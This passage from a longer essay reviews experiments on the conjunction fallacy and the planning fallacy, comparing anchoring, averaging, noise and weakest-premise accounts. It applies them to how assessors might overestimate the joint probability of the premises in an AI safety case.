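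A similar objection applies to the word "and". Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) point out that it can express an order of events, a cause, or a collection, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". The collection reading would excuse the answer, because more people are friends or colleagues than are both. The causal reading would not, because "an invasion and, as a result, a suspension of relations" is even less probable than both events happening.

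#### Bets and clearer conjunctions

If the word "probable" causes the error, asking people to bet should remove it, since anyone who wants to win has a reason to pick the likelier event. The imaginary bet in the Linda problem lowered the error rate from above 80% to 56%. Tversky and Kahneman also asked students which of three colour sequences they would bet on to appear somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. The second sequence was the first with a green added at the front, so it could win only if the first did too. Even so, 65% of those who played for a real $25 chose the second sequence, and only 2% chose the third.

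Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that the students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, in any order. On that reading, the second sequence is about twice as likely as the first (0.082 against 0.041). This is possible, but Tversky and Kahneman showed another 88 students only the first two sequences, with an argument for each. Of these, 76% accepted the argument that the first must appear whenever the second does, so most people could understand the bet as intended.

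In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues accepted that the classic experiments left legitimate doubts about how people understood both the word "probable" and the single statement. They therefore combined bets with statements that were unmistakably conjunctions. Their subjects committed the fallacy as often when betting as when the question used the word "probability".

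The remaining objection is that people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Researchers can block this reading by listing the non-feminist bank teller as an extra option, a technique that Tentori and Crupi (2012) describe in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) designed bets to discourage this reading and make the conjunction clear. Their subjects still often valued the bet on the conjunction more highly, although it could not be worth more.

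Later work mostly supports this reply. Moro (2009), in *On the nature of the conjunction fallacy*, reviewed the experiments on misunderstanding and judged the case against it as the main explanation to be stronger than the case for it. Pagin (2019), in *Exploring the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, tried to prevent the "not a feminist" reading in a test with 157 participants, but this did not reliably reduce the fallacy. He also tested the idea that people commit the fallacy because they overlook that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. His attempt to correct this had a much smaller effect than the idea predicts.

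In a larger, preregistered study with 1,032 participants, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a 2001 experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman had designed together to settle part of their disagreement. They used two character sketches and varied the wording of the conjunction. They found the effect for Linda, with no sign that ambiguous wording caused it, but found no effect for the other character, James. This suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sketch.

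Hertwig and Gigerenzer have established that wording and context strongly influence how often people break the conjunction rule, so a figure such as 89% does not measure how many people misunderstand probability. But experiments with bets and clearer statements have shown that a substantial share of people break the rule even after researchers remove the main ambiguities. Whether people misread the question or reason badly matters less to someone who has to act on an assessor's number than it does to psychologists. If an assessor says 0.9 to mean "very plausible" and a regulator reads it as a 90% chance, the regulator is still overconfident. A misreading should be easier to fix than a reasoning error, though, since a clearer question may be enough.

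### From a list of premises to a story

An assessor who sees five premises in a table has no character sketch to match them against. The Linda results give little reason to expect an error there, because almost everyone followed the conjunction rule without the sketch. But Fischhoff's subjects overestimated conjunctions when they had only spinners to judge, so representativeness cannot be the whole explanation for the error.

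A story does not always make the error worse. Fischhoff's landfill story hardly changed his subjects' estimates, possibly because the spinners already fixed the chance of each step and the story had little left to influence. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had to supply the probabilities themselves, as an assessor usually does.

In a written safety case, a story is most likely to enter through explanations. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help a non-expert attack a power grid, then adds that this is because the model loses track of long sequences of steps. The claim with the explanation is less probable, because the model might fail for some other reason, but it may be more convincing, just as the killing was with a motive. If the developer has tested the explanation, the results are evidence and should raise confidence in the plain claim as well. If the explanation is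 a guess, like the lawyer's guess about the motive, it should not raise confidence.

Stories can also lead people to overestimate a danger. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote, worried in 1985 about how the conjunction fallacy might affect people's estimates of nuclear reactor failures. The forecasters gave the higher probability to the version that included an invasion. Each risk model in the cyber template is a story of this kind. A vivid one could lead an assessor to overestimate the risk of that attack, or remind the assessor of a danger that the rest of the case had missed.

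Tversky and Kahneman gave one reason why scenarios might favour success. A scenario is well suited to describing an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works. It is less suited to describing the failure of a careful plan, even when failure is equally probable, because failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. The same is true of an inability argument. The developer can tell a single story in which the right tests, run properly on a fully elicited model, found no dangerous capability. Someone who doubts the argument has to point to separate possibilities, such as a threshold set too high or a tool that users add six months after release, and each may seem unlikely on its own.

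## Anchoring, averaging and noise as explanations

Representativeness cannot explain the errors people made with Fischhoff's spinners, and it may not fully explain the Linda answers either. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes two experiments that Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 1991. One compared problems like Linda's with questions about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, about whom nobody has a stereotype. When the parts had matching probabilities, people committed the conjunction fallacy about as often with the aliens as with Linda. The other joined statements about two different people, such as Linda being an active feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz. No one person could resemble that combination, but the fallacy was just as frequent.

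Both results suggest that much of the error arises when people combine probabilities, whatever the events are. Psychologists disagree about how people combine them. The main proposals are specific enough to apply to the five-premise example, where the premises have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95 and the product is 0.62. Most experiments used only two parts, so the five-premise figures below illustrate what each proposal implies and are not findings.

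### Starting from one number and adjusting too little

The oldest proposal is anchoring, in which people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who started from 10% and 45% among those who started from 65%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

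People start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. When they judge the chance that all seven draws from the bag that is 90% red will be red, they start at 0.9 and stop before they get down to the correct answer, 0.48. When they judge the chance of at least one red in seven draws from the bag that is 10% red, they start at 0.1 and stop before they get up to 0.52. The same habit explains both of Bar-Hillel's results. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to underestimate the chance of failure in a complex system such as a nuclear reactor, where any one of many essential components can fail.

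An assessor who anchors on a typical premise of the example starts at about 0.91. Moving half the distance to 0.62, the probability that every premise holds, gives an answer of 0.77. Half is a guess, but early experiments give it some support. Cohen and colleagues' subjects estimated the chance that three events of probability 0.5 would all happen at 0.30 on average, a little over half of the way from 0.5 to the true 0.125. The average estimates for equal spinners in Fischhoff's study, and for events of probability 0.25 in both studies, cover between 43% and 60% of the distance. An assessor who anchors on the doubts makes the matching error, starting at the average doubt of 0.09 and moving halfway to 0.38, the chance that at least one premise is false, for an answer of 0.23.

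This account is weak because it does not specify in advance which number people will start from. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found a case where the starting point seems to have been even odds. One group chose values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of exceeding the true figure. A second group saw the median values and gave odds for them. Unbiased odds would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people who are asked for odds start from one half. An assessor who did this with the five premises would end up between 0.50 and 0.62, which is too low. Anchoring can explain an error in either direction unless the researcher fixes the anchor beforehand.

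#### The first premise on the list

People might also anchor on whichever premise they read first. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect in mental arithmetic. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The right answer is 40,320. In five seconds a person can multiply only the first few numbers and must extrapolate from there. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in the descending order but only 6 in the ascending one.

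Both groups extrapolated too little, and because multiplying by numbers above one makes a product grow, their guesses were far too low. Multiplying probabilities makes a product shrink, so the same habit would leave an estimate too high. An assessor might multiply the probabilities of the first two premises and then make only a small allowance for the rest. The partial product is 0.90 if the list starts with the two strongest premises and 0.77 if it starts with the two weakest.

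This is only indirect evidence about a list of premises, because the students did arithmetic under time pressure, while a reviewer has days and can use a calculator. Fischhoff's subjects expected the first spinner to influence players, but his sequential lottery produced estimates much like those for the other presentations. The first premise could plausibly affect a reviewer's overall estimate, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

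### Averaging the probabilities

A different proposal is that people never try to multiply. They take some kind of average of the parts, which is an easier operation. In the version that Nilsson, Winman, Juslin and Hansson put forward in 2009, the lower probability gets more weight:

estimate for A and B = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

The rule is called a configural weighted average because the weight of each probability depends on whether it is the lower or the higher of the two. The lower one gets the weight β, which is between 0.5 and 1. Nilsson and colleagues set β at 0.80 when they tested the rule in 2013. For capability elicitation at 0.85 and correct measurement at 0.95, the rule gives 0.68 + 0.19 = 0.87, while the product is 0.81.

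Such an average can never fall below the lower of the two probabilities, because it equals the lower probability plus a fraction, 1 − β, of the gap between them. When the two probabilities differ and β is below 1, the average exceeds the lower one, which is a conjunction fallacy.

There is no agreed way to extend the rule to five premises. One possibility is to weight the weakest premise by 0.8 and the average of the other four by 0.2, which gives about 0.87. This is higher than the estimate anchoring would produce. It is also impossible, because the probability that all five premises hold can't exceed that of the weakest one, which is 0.85.

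#### Better knowledge of the parts

In Nilsson and colleagues' marble experiment, a second round of samples barely reduced the students' overestimation of pairs, from 0.18 to 0.17. But it did help them rank the pairs by probability, raising the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.62. We would expect this if the students were averaging, because better inputs improve the ranking but averaging still makes all the estimates too high.

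The researchers compared the two rules person by person, leaving out students who answered the same question very differently the second time. They fed each student's estimates for single marbles into both rules and checked which came closer to that student's estimates for pairs. The weighted average did better for 14 of 19 students in the first round and for 13 of 21 in the second, although the second difference was not statistically significant. The minority whose estimates fitted the product ranked the pairs well and gave accurate estimates. Students whose estimates fitted the average ranked the pairs equally well, but their estimates were too high.

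#### Why averaging might be sensible

Juslin, Nilsson and Winman argued in 2009 that averaging is a reasonable response to limited capacity and poor information. As Nilsson and colleagues summarise the argument, weighting the smaller number heavily and the larger one lightly takes less mental effort than multiplying them. Averaging also loses little accuracy when the inputs are unreliable. In computer simulations with noisy samples, the averages correlated with the true joint probabilities as well as the products did. The correlation was highest at a β of 0.80, no matter how noisy the samples were.

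Noise in the ratings might be a reason to average the premises' probabilities instead of multiplying them, because errors build up in a product but not in an average. If the assessor rates each of the five premises 0.05 too low, the product falls by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47, but the average falls by only 0.05.

That defence concerns only ranking, though, and a developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release also needs the probability itself. Even the ranking depends on comparing conjunctions of the same size. Five premises at 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, and fourteen have a product of 0.49, but the average is 0.95 in both cases, so a reviewer who averages would rate the two arguments equally.

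#### Evidence for and against

In 1996, Fisk and Pidgeon asked people to estimate the probabilities of both the parts and the conjunctions in ten scenarios, including Linda's. Costello and Watts reprint the average answer to each question, and the table below averages those figures again by type of pair. The product column assumes independence, and the weighted average uses a β of 0.80.

| Type of pair | Lower part | Higher part | Product | Weighted average | People's estimate |
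|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both unlikely | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The weighted average fits the first two rows almost exactly. In the first row, which most resembles a safety argument, people's estimates were well above the product. Some of that gap may be justified, because two statements that both suit the same scenario probably tend to be true together.

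The last row is a problem for the rule because people's estimates were lower than the probability of the less likely part, and an average cannot be lower than both of the numbers it averages. The 2009 version deals with this by adding random error, which sometimes pushes an individual answer below that probability. But random error pushes answers up as often as down, so, as Costello and Watts point out, at least half of all answers should still be conjunction fallacies for any pair. Observed rates range from about 10%, for some pairs of unlikely events, to 85%.

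The averaging rule fits even less well when the parts are equally likely. The average for three half-black spinners is 0.5, but Fischhoff's subjects said 0.34. For drawing three blue balls from a jar that was 90% blue, the average is 0.90 and the true chance is 0.729. Abel and colleagues' subjects did not overestimate that chance.

These group results may combine people who answered in different ways. Fischhoff's noncoherent subjects, who nearly always broke the conjunction rule, gave an average estimate of 0.53 for the sets with a true probability of 0.125. The parts of those sets had an average probability between about 0.50 and 0.56 in the two constructions described earlier. His coherent subjects said 0.15. So the noncoherent subjects answered roughly as if they were averaging, and the coherent subjects roughly as if they were multiplying. Nilsson and colleagues found a similar division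 among their students.

### Correct reasoning with a noisy memory

Costello and Watts reject the idea that people use the wrong rule. In their account people follow probability theory, but their memories are unreliable. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person estimates the probability of an event by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the episode, so that a case in which the event happened counts as one in which it did not, or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

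(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

The errors cancel out only if P is one half. Suppose an event happened in 10 of 100 remembered episodes and d is 0.05. On average, the person misses 0.5 of the 10 and wrongly adds 4.5 of the other 90, so the estimate is 14%. Average estimates are too high for rare events and too low for common ones because the larger group of episodes, with or without the event, produces more misreadings.

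The conjunction fallacy then happens by chance, because estimates for the part and for the conjunction both vary and the conjunction's sometimes comes out higher. But this can happen at most half the time, and many studies found higher rates. In the 2016 paper, Costello and Watts added the assumption that people misread conjunctions more often than single events because they have to classify two things. With this extra error, Δd, the average estimate for a conjunction can exceed the average for its part, but only if the conjunction's true probability is below one half and close to that of the part.

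They found some support for the extra error in experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson, who showed people sets of 20 coloured shapes. The participants estimated the chance that a random item would be, for example, a square, or a red square:

| True probability | Average estimate, single feature | True probability | Average estimate, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
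| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Estimates for two features varied more from person to person and were further from the truth, as the added assumption requires. The best-fitting values were 0.05 for d and 0.04 for Δd, so the total error rate for a conjunction is 0.09. The fit is poorer in the middle, where the model gives 0.42 and people said 0.50. The last row, for a joint probability of 0.8, matters most for safety arguments. People's estimate there was right, and in a second experiment it was slightly low, at 0.78.

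#### The five premises with noise

If an error-free judgement of the five-premise argument would be 0.62, an error rate of 0.09 lowers it to 0.60. This is the only proposal that predicts a slight underestimate for a short argument with strong premises. It agrees with Abel and colleagues' finding that people avoid extreme answers and so do not overestimate likely conjunctions. Costello and Watts expect the error rate to grow with the complexity of the event but give no formula, so the rate for five premises could well be higher than 0.09, which would bring the answer closer to 0.50.

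Noise would also affect the estimates for the individual premises, which changes the comparison. In their simulations, Costello and Watts work backwards from people's stated probabilities to the underlying ones. With d at 0.05, a stated 0.85 corresponds to an underlying 0.89, a stated 0.90 to 0.94, and a stated 0.95 to certainty. The underlying values for the five premises multiply to 0.79, which noise lowers to 0.74. The assessor's joint estimate would then be 0.12 above the product of the stated probabilities, even though the assessor had combined the premises correctly. The joint estimate would also be closer than that product to the assessor's real opinion. However, reviewers who write 0.95 seem unlikely to mean certainty, and the calculation depends heavily on the two premises rated 0.95.

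#### Tests of the noise account

The simulations reproduced Fisk and Pidgeon's fallacy rates closely, with a correlation of 0.95 across 29 pairs. But the program took the observed fallacy rates as an input and searched through the possible joint probabilities for each pair, so some of this agreement comes from fitting. Some of the simulated estimates also differed in size from people's. For one pair, whose parts had probabilities of 0.84 and 0.21, people's average estimate of the conjunction was 0.42 and the simulated estimate was 0.22.

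Costello and Watts's favourite test uses four estimates from the same person. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) always equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Noise distorts each estimate, but with equal error rates the distortions cancel, and people's average answers do satisfy the equation almost exactly. Costello and Watts took this as strong evidence that people reason by the laws of probability. However, the weighted average also satisfies the equation if people put the greater weight on the higher part when judging a disjunction. With parts at 0.85 and 0.95, it gives 0.87 for both and 0.93 for at least one, and each pair sums to 1.80. In 2016 Costello and Watts acknowledged that this result does not separate the two accounts, and they looked for small differences between the two sums that would.

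Other results count against noise as the main cause. If it were, the people whose answers fluctuated most should commit the most fallacies. Nilsson and colleagues measured how much each student's answers to the same question varied and found almost no correlation with that student's rate of fallacies, although with fewer than 30 students they could have missed a modest one. Bar-Hillel's bets are also hard to explain by noise. With an error rate of 0.09, Costello and Watts's model puts the average estimate at 0.48 for the seven red draws and 0.50 for the single draw, so people should lean slightly towards the single draw, but a significant majority chose the seven. The model is about remembered episodes, though, so it may not apply to a bag whose contents the experimenter has described.

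A single fixed error rate also doesn't fit Fischhoff's spinner results. His subjects estimated a probability of 0.08 for sets of spinners whose true probability was 0.002, which requires an error rate of about 0.08. At that rate, the estimate should be 0.18 for sets with a true probability of 0.125, but it was 0.32.

### Starting from the weakest premise

In *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose that most people judge the probability of two events both happening by anchoring on the less likely one, then adjusting up or down by an amount unrelated to the other event. They suggest that people learn to do this from experience. If a football game needs two boys, and one turns up 20% of the time and the other 85%, whether there is a game depends mostly on the first boy.

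On this account, an assessor would start from the 0.85 assigned to the capability elicitation premise and might give that figure for the whole argument, ignoring the doubts about the other four premises.

In their first study, 80 students and staff judged five short sketches. One was about Ollie, who has a degree in violin performance and might be a mountaineer, a music teacher or both. In 19% of all judgements the conjunction got exactly the same number as the less likely part, and in 3% the same number as the more likely part. These counts leave out people who gave one number for everything. Statistically, only the estimate for the less likely part helped to predict the estimate for the conjunction. In the second study, 60 students judged pairs of weather events such as "cloudy and cold". The estimate for the less likely event accounted for 41% of the variation in the estimates for the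 conjunction, and the estimate for the more likely event accounted for 6%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the lower part would also dominate if people multiplied correctly. With parts at 0.2 and 0.85, raising the lower one by 0.1 adds 0.085 to the product, while raising the higher one by 0.1 adds only 0.02. In simulations by Fisk and colleagues, the less likely part accounted for 55 to 58% of the variation with multiplication and about 61% with the weighted average, while the more likely part accounted for 1 to 2% and about 4%. The more likely event accounted for more of the variation in the weather study than under either rule, which Fisk and colleagues attribute to a minority who start from the more likely part.

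Fisk and colleagues put more trust in a comparison with disjunctions. By the laws of probability, the distance from a conjunction to its less likely part equals the distance from the more likely part to the disjunction. Both multiplying and averaging preserve this equality, but separate random adjustments would break it. The two distances were uncorrelated in all five sketches and in ten of the twelve weather pairs, which favours their account. But they concede that the rival models would predict roughly the same results if people's answers contained enough random error. They also concede that no single judgement could refute their model, because it allows either starting point and an adjustment in either direction.

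The direction of the adjustment was not random. People who committed the fallacy with Ollie committed it an average of 2.1 times across the other four sketches, compared with 0.9 times for people who avoided it with Ollie. Fisk and colleagues suggest that some people know a conjunction should be less likely and therefore always adjust downward, without knowing by how much. If so, a reviewer who knows only that rule would give an estimate below 0.85, but there is no reason to expect an estimate of 0.62.

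### Splitting the difference, and then calculating

Most premises in a safety case are claims about unique events, whose probabilities can't be estimated by counting how often they happen. *Naive Probability* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014) proposes that people have two methods for estimating such probabilities. The intuitive method uses no numbers. A person represents a belief as a position on a line from impossible to certain, with only about eight distinguishable steps. When the two parts of a conjunction have different positions, the person moves the two markers towards each other until they meet, which amounts to averaging them. In the deliberate method, people use numbers and can multiply them.

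An assessor judging by intuition would therefore give the five-premise argument a probability of about 0.91. On a probability scale with eight steps, 0.85 and 0.90 would both round to the same mark, so the weakest premise might not stand out.

In their first experiment, 42 people recruited online judged 16 pairs of real possibilities in politics, sport and science. On average they gave the two parts probabilities of 38% and 37%, and the conjunction 29%. Averaging the parts would have given between 37 and 38%, and multiplying 38% by 37% gives 14%, so neither method alone explains the 29%. The events in each pair were related, so 14% is not the correct answer. Two thirds of the participants gave the conjunction a figure between those of its parts on at least half of the trials.

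How people estimated the conjunction seemed to depend on when they were asked. When they judged it before its parts, 25% of their estimates were close to the product of the parts' probabilities, compared with 42% when they judged it last. More people apparently calculated once they had put numbers on the parts. But even when the conjunction came last, 46% of the sets of answers broke the laws of probability, compared with 61% when it came first.

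Khemlani and colleagues counted an answer as a product or an average if it was within 12.5 percentage points of the exact value, a wide margin when the values are small. Their best-fitting model used the average for answers that broke the laws of probability and the product for the rest. Because the choice of method depended on the answer being explained, the model's better fit is weak evidence that people use two methods.

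### More premises and a different order

Most of these accounts predict similar estimates for two parts but diverge as the number of parts grows. The table applies each account to the two games with a 0.9 chance per draw and to two invented arguments. The anchoring row assumes that people anchor on a typical part and adjust halfway, and the noise row assumes an error rate of 0.09 for the joint judgement only.

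| Procedure | Three draws at 0.90 | Seven draws at 0.90 | Five-premise example | Fourteen premises at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Weakest part, before adjustment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

In the game experiments, Abel and colleagues' subjects did not overestimate the probability for three draws, which fits noise and multiplying and counts against the other explanations. Most of Bar-Hillel's subjects preferred a bet on seven draws to a bet with a 0.50 chance of winning, which fits anchoring, averaging and judging by the weakest part, but not noise or multiplying. None of these explanations fits both results. People may use different procedures for different tasks. Abel and colleagues asked for estimates, while Bar-Hillel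 asked for a choice between bets, and a person making that choice may never estimate the probability for the seven draws.

The three explanations predict very different estimates for long arguments. An assessor who averages would give fourteen premises at 0.95 a joint probability of 0.95, nearly twice the correct figure of 0.49. Adding a fifteenth premise at 0.99 would raise that estimate slightly when it should fall. An assessor who anchors would lower the estimate as premises were added, but not by enough. Noise would cause almost no error when the correct figure is 0.49, and would push estimates up only for arguments that are more likely to fail than to hold.

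The order of the premises doesn't affect their product. If people anchor on the first premise and adjust halfway, starting the list with one of the strongest gives 0.79 and starting with the weakest gives 0.74. But if people average as they read, combining each new premise with their running estimate and giving the lower of the two a weight of 0.80, the weakest premise lowers the estimate most when it comes last, because no stronger premises follow to raise it again. A list that runs from strongest to weakest then gives 0.86, and one that runs from weakest to strongest gives 0.90. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about which order makes the argument look better, and researchers could test them by showing the same five premises to two groups of reviewers in opposite orders.

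## The planning fallacy and plans that need every step

A plan succeeds only if several conditions all hold. The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better or faster than similar past projects did. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The term "planning fallacy" comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, published as a paper in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after missing many earlier schedules, and that engineers do the same with repairs to power stations.

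### Predicted and actual completion times

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Their predictions for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students finished by then. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

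In later studies the students predicted when they would finish school assignments, chores such as fixing a bicycle, and an hour-long computer exercise:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | – |
| School project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| Project outside school | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
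| School project (later study) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |
| Computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | – |

The last two columns matter most for a safety argument. A student finishes on time only if nothing important goes wrong, so their certainty about the date is in effect an estimate of a joint probability. Those estimates were 27 to 40 percentage points higher than the share of students who finished on time.

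The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted a longer time for their thesis tended to take longer (correlation 0.77). Similarly, many of Nilsson and colleagues' students ranked pairs of marbles well but gave estimates that were too high.

### Why a plan looks safer than it is

Tversky and Kahneman attributed optimism about plans to people overestimating conjunctions. A company launching a new product needs each of a series of events to happen, and people who overestimate the chance that all of them will happen expect the plan to succeed. A related error is underestimating the chance that a reactor will fail, when the failure of any one essential component is enough. In an inability argument, overestimating the chance that every premise is true is the same mistake as underestimating the chance that at least one is false, because the two probabilities add up to one.

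Kahneman and Tversky applied this reasoning to a building project, which finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. If there are ten possible disturbances like these, each independent and with a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Planners often add some extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought this was rarely enough, because people anchor on the original estimate.

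In their account, planners go wrong because they think about the parts of their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out, which is also why experience does not correct them. Their errors lean towards optimism because they overestimate the probability that every part will go as planned.

### Separating the possible causes

To find out whether planners combine the steps badly, a researcher would have to ask for the probability of each step as well as of the whole plan. For example, a student who gives ten independent steps a probability of 0.95 each and the whole plan 0.84 has combined them incorrectly, because their product is about 0.60. If the student never thought of the printer breaking down, the mistake is leaving out a step. Buehler and colleagues did not ask about separate steps, so their results cannot be used to measure how badly students combine them.

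They did collect evidence that people overlook obstacles. In one study, students said their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about problems with earlier projects. People who do not think of an obstacle give it no weight, however well they combine probabilities. The worst-case dates for the thesis also suggest that students overlooked obstacles. Students assuming that everything would go badly did not need to judge the chance that everything would go well, yet their dates were still a week too early on average, although the difference was not statistically significant.

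People don't say everything that affects their predictions, though. In the study with the computer exercise, only 4% of students mentioned the deadline, but students given two weeks predicted finishing four days later than students given one week. Some students may also have considered obstacles without mentioning them.

Other students, acting as observers, predicted when someone else would finish the exercise. The people doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Observers who saw only the person's thoughts and plans, plus basic details such as the deadline, still predicted 8.0 days. Of these observers, 59% mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the people doing the exercise. If the optimism came only from a shared difficulty in combining the steps of a plan, the observers should also have been too optimistic. Instead they were too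 pessimistic, and no more accurate overall.

Wishful thinking is another possible cause, though some evidence counts against it. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions, and these students were as optimistic as the rest. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people often underestimate costs and durations even when they pay a penalty for it. But Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, review studies in which prompting people to consider obstacles sometimes failed to lengthen their predictions, and they suggest that people who want to finish early dismiss the obstacles as irrelevant.

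People can also explain away past failures. Buehler and colleagues asked students why an earlier project of their own, and one of a friend's, had been late. The students blamed their own delays on causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for their friends' delays. A developer whose earlier inability claim turned out to be wrong could likewise blame one unusual tool and see no reason to doubt the next claim. Some such explanations are true, and the students may have chosen to describe delays that really were exceptional.

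In large public projects, some of the optimism may be deliberate, because promoters can understate cost and duration to win approval. Bent Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo have argued that both delusion and deception contribute to overruns. Students had little to gain by deceiving anyone about a bicycle repair, so the planning fallacy can occur without deception, but we cannot infer from their results how much of the Sydney overrun came from honest error. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article published by the Project Management Institute, compares two sets of project data and finds little or no planning fallacy in one of them. It also reports that the way clients choose contractors affects performance, and concludes that cognitive bias cannot be the only cause.

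The planning studies are therefore good evidence that people are overconfident about whole plans in real life, but weak evidence that conjunctive overestimation is the cause. The experiments with spinners and marbles are better evidence of conjunctive overestimation, because the participants knew or could see the probability of every part.

### Listing the steps before estimating

If people are optimistic because they overlook steps, listing the steps first should make their predictions longer. Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) describes one of Kruger and Evans's experiments, in which people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for predicted more days. Kruger and Evans argued that a short description of a task brings only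 some of its parts to mind and that a list supplies the rest.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts are listed. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. One group read only that description. The other groups had the same job but also read that it included either adding italics and bold type, which is quick, or adding special phonetic characters, which is slow. After adjustment for computer skills, estimates averaged 9.7 minutes for the plain description, 6.3 with the quick parts named and 11.5 with the slow parts named. Compared with the plain description, the drop for the quick parts was statistically reliable, but the rise for the slow parts was not.

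The position of the named step also affected estimates. Students imagined getting ready for a date after jogging. They estimated 74 minutes on average when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their running clothes, and 49 when it mentioned the last, putting on their chosen clothes. When it mentioned no steps, they estimated 58. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine the activities after the named step more thoroughly than those before it. Naming steps that most people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, had no reliable effect.

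Wiese and colleagues report that listing a task's parts works less well when the task has few parts or lies far in the future, and that two earlier studies of similar methods found no benefit. Asking for a detailed plan can even increase optimism, presumably because the planner pictures success more clearly. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers break up a to-do list and did not find that this reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) reported in a conference poster that listing raises time estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance (aleatory uncertainty) rather than from missing knowledge. A poster is preliminary evidence, but if the result holds, listing might help less with safety arguments, where most of the uncertainty is about facts the assessor does not know.

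In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues asked some participants to plan backwards, starting at the finish and working back to the present. These participants predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards. In the fourth experiment, which compared predictions with actual completion times, predictions were less biased after planning backwards. Participants' answers to follow-up questions suggested that planning backwards may draw attention to interruptions and obstacles.

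A safety case already lists its premises, which should help a reviewer who would otherwise have overlooked some of them. But a list of premises resembles a list of steps to success more than a list of ways the argument could fail. Revising a time estimate is also simpler, because a person who remembers another errand adds its duration to the total, whereas a reviewer who reads another premise has to multiply by its probability.

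### Predicting from the record of similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky proposed estimating how long a project will take from how long similar projects usually take, rather than from the parts of its plan. Researchers now call this the outside view. The record of past projects already includes delays of every kind, so the planner does not try to imagine how the project might go wrong.

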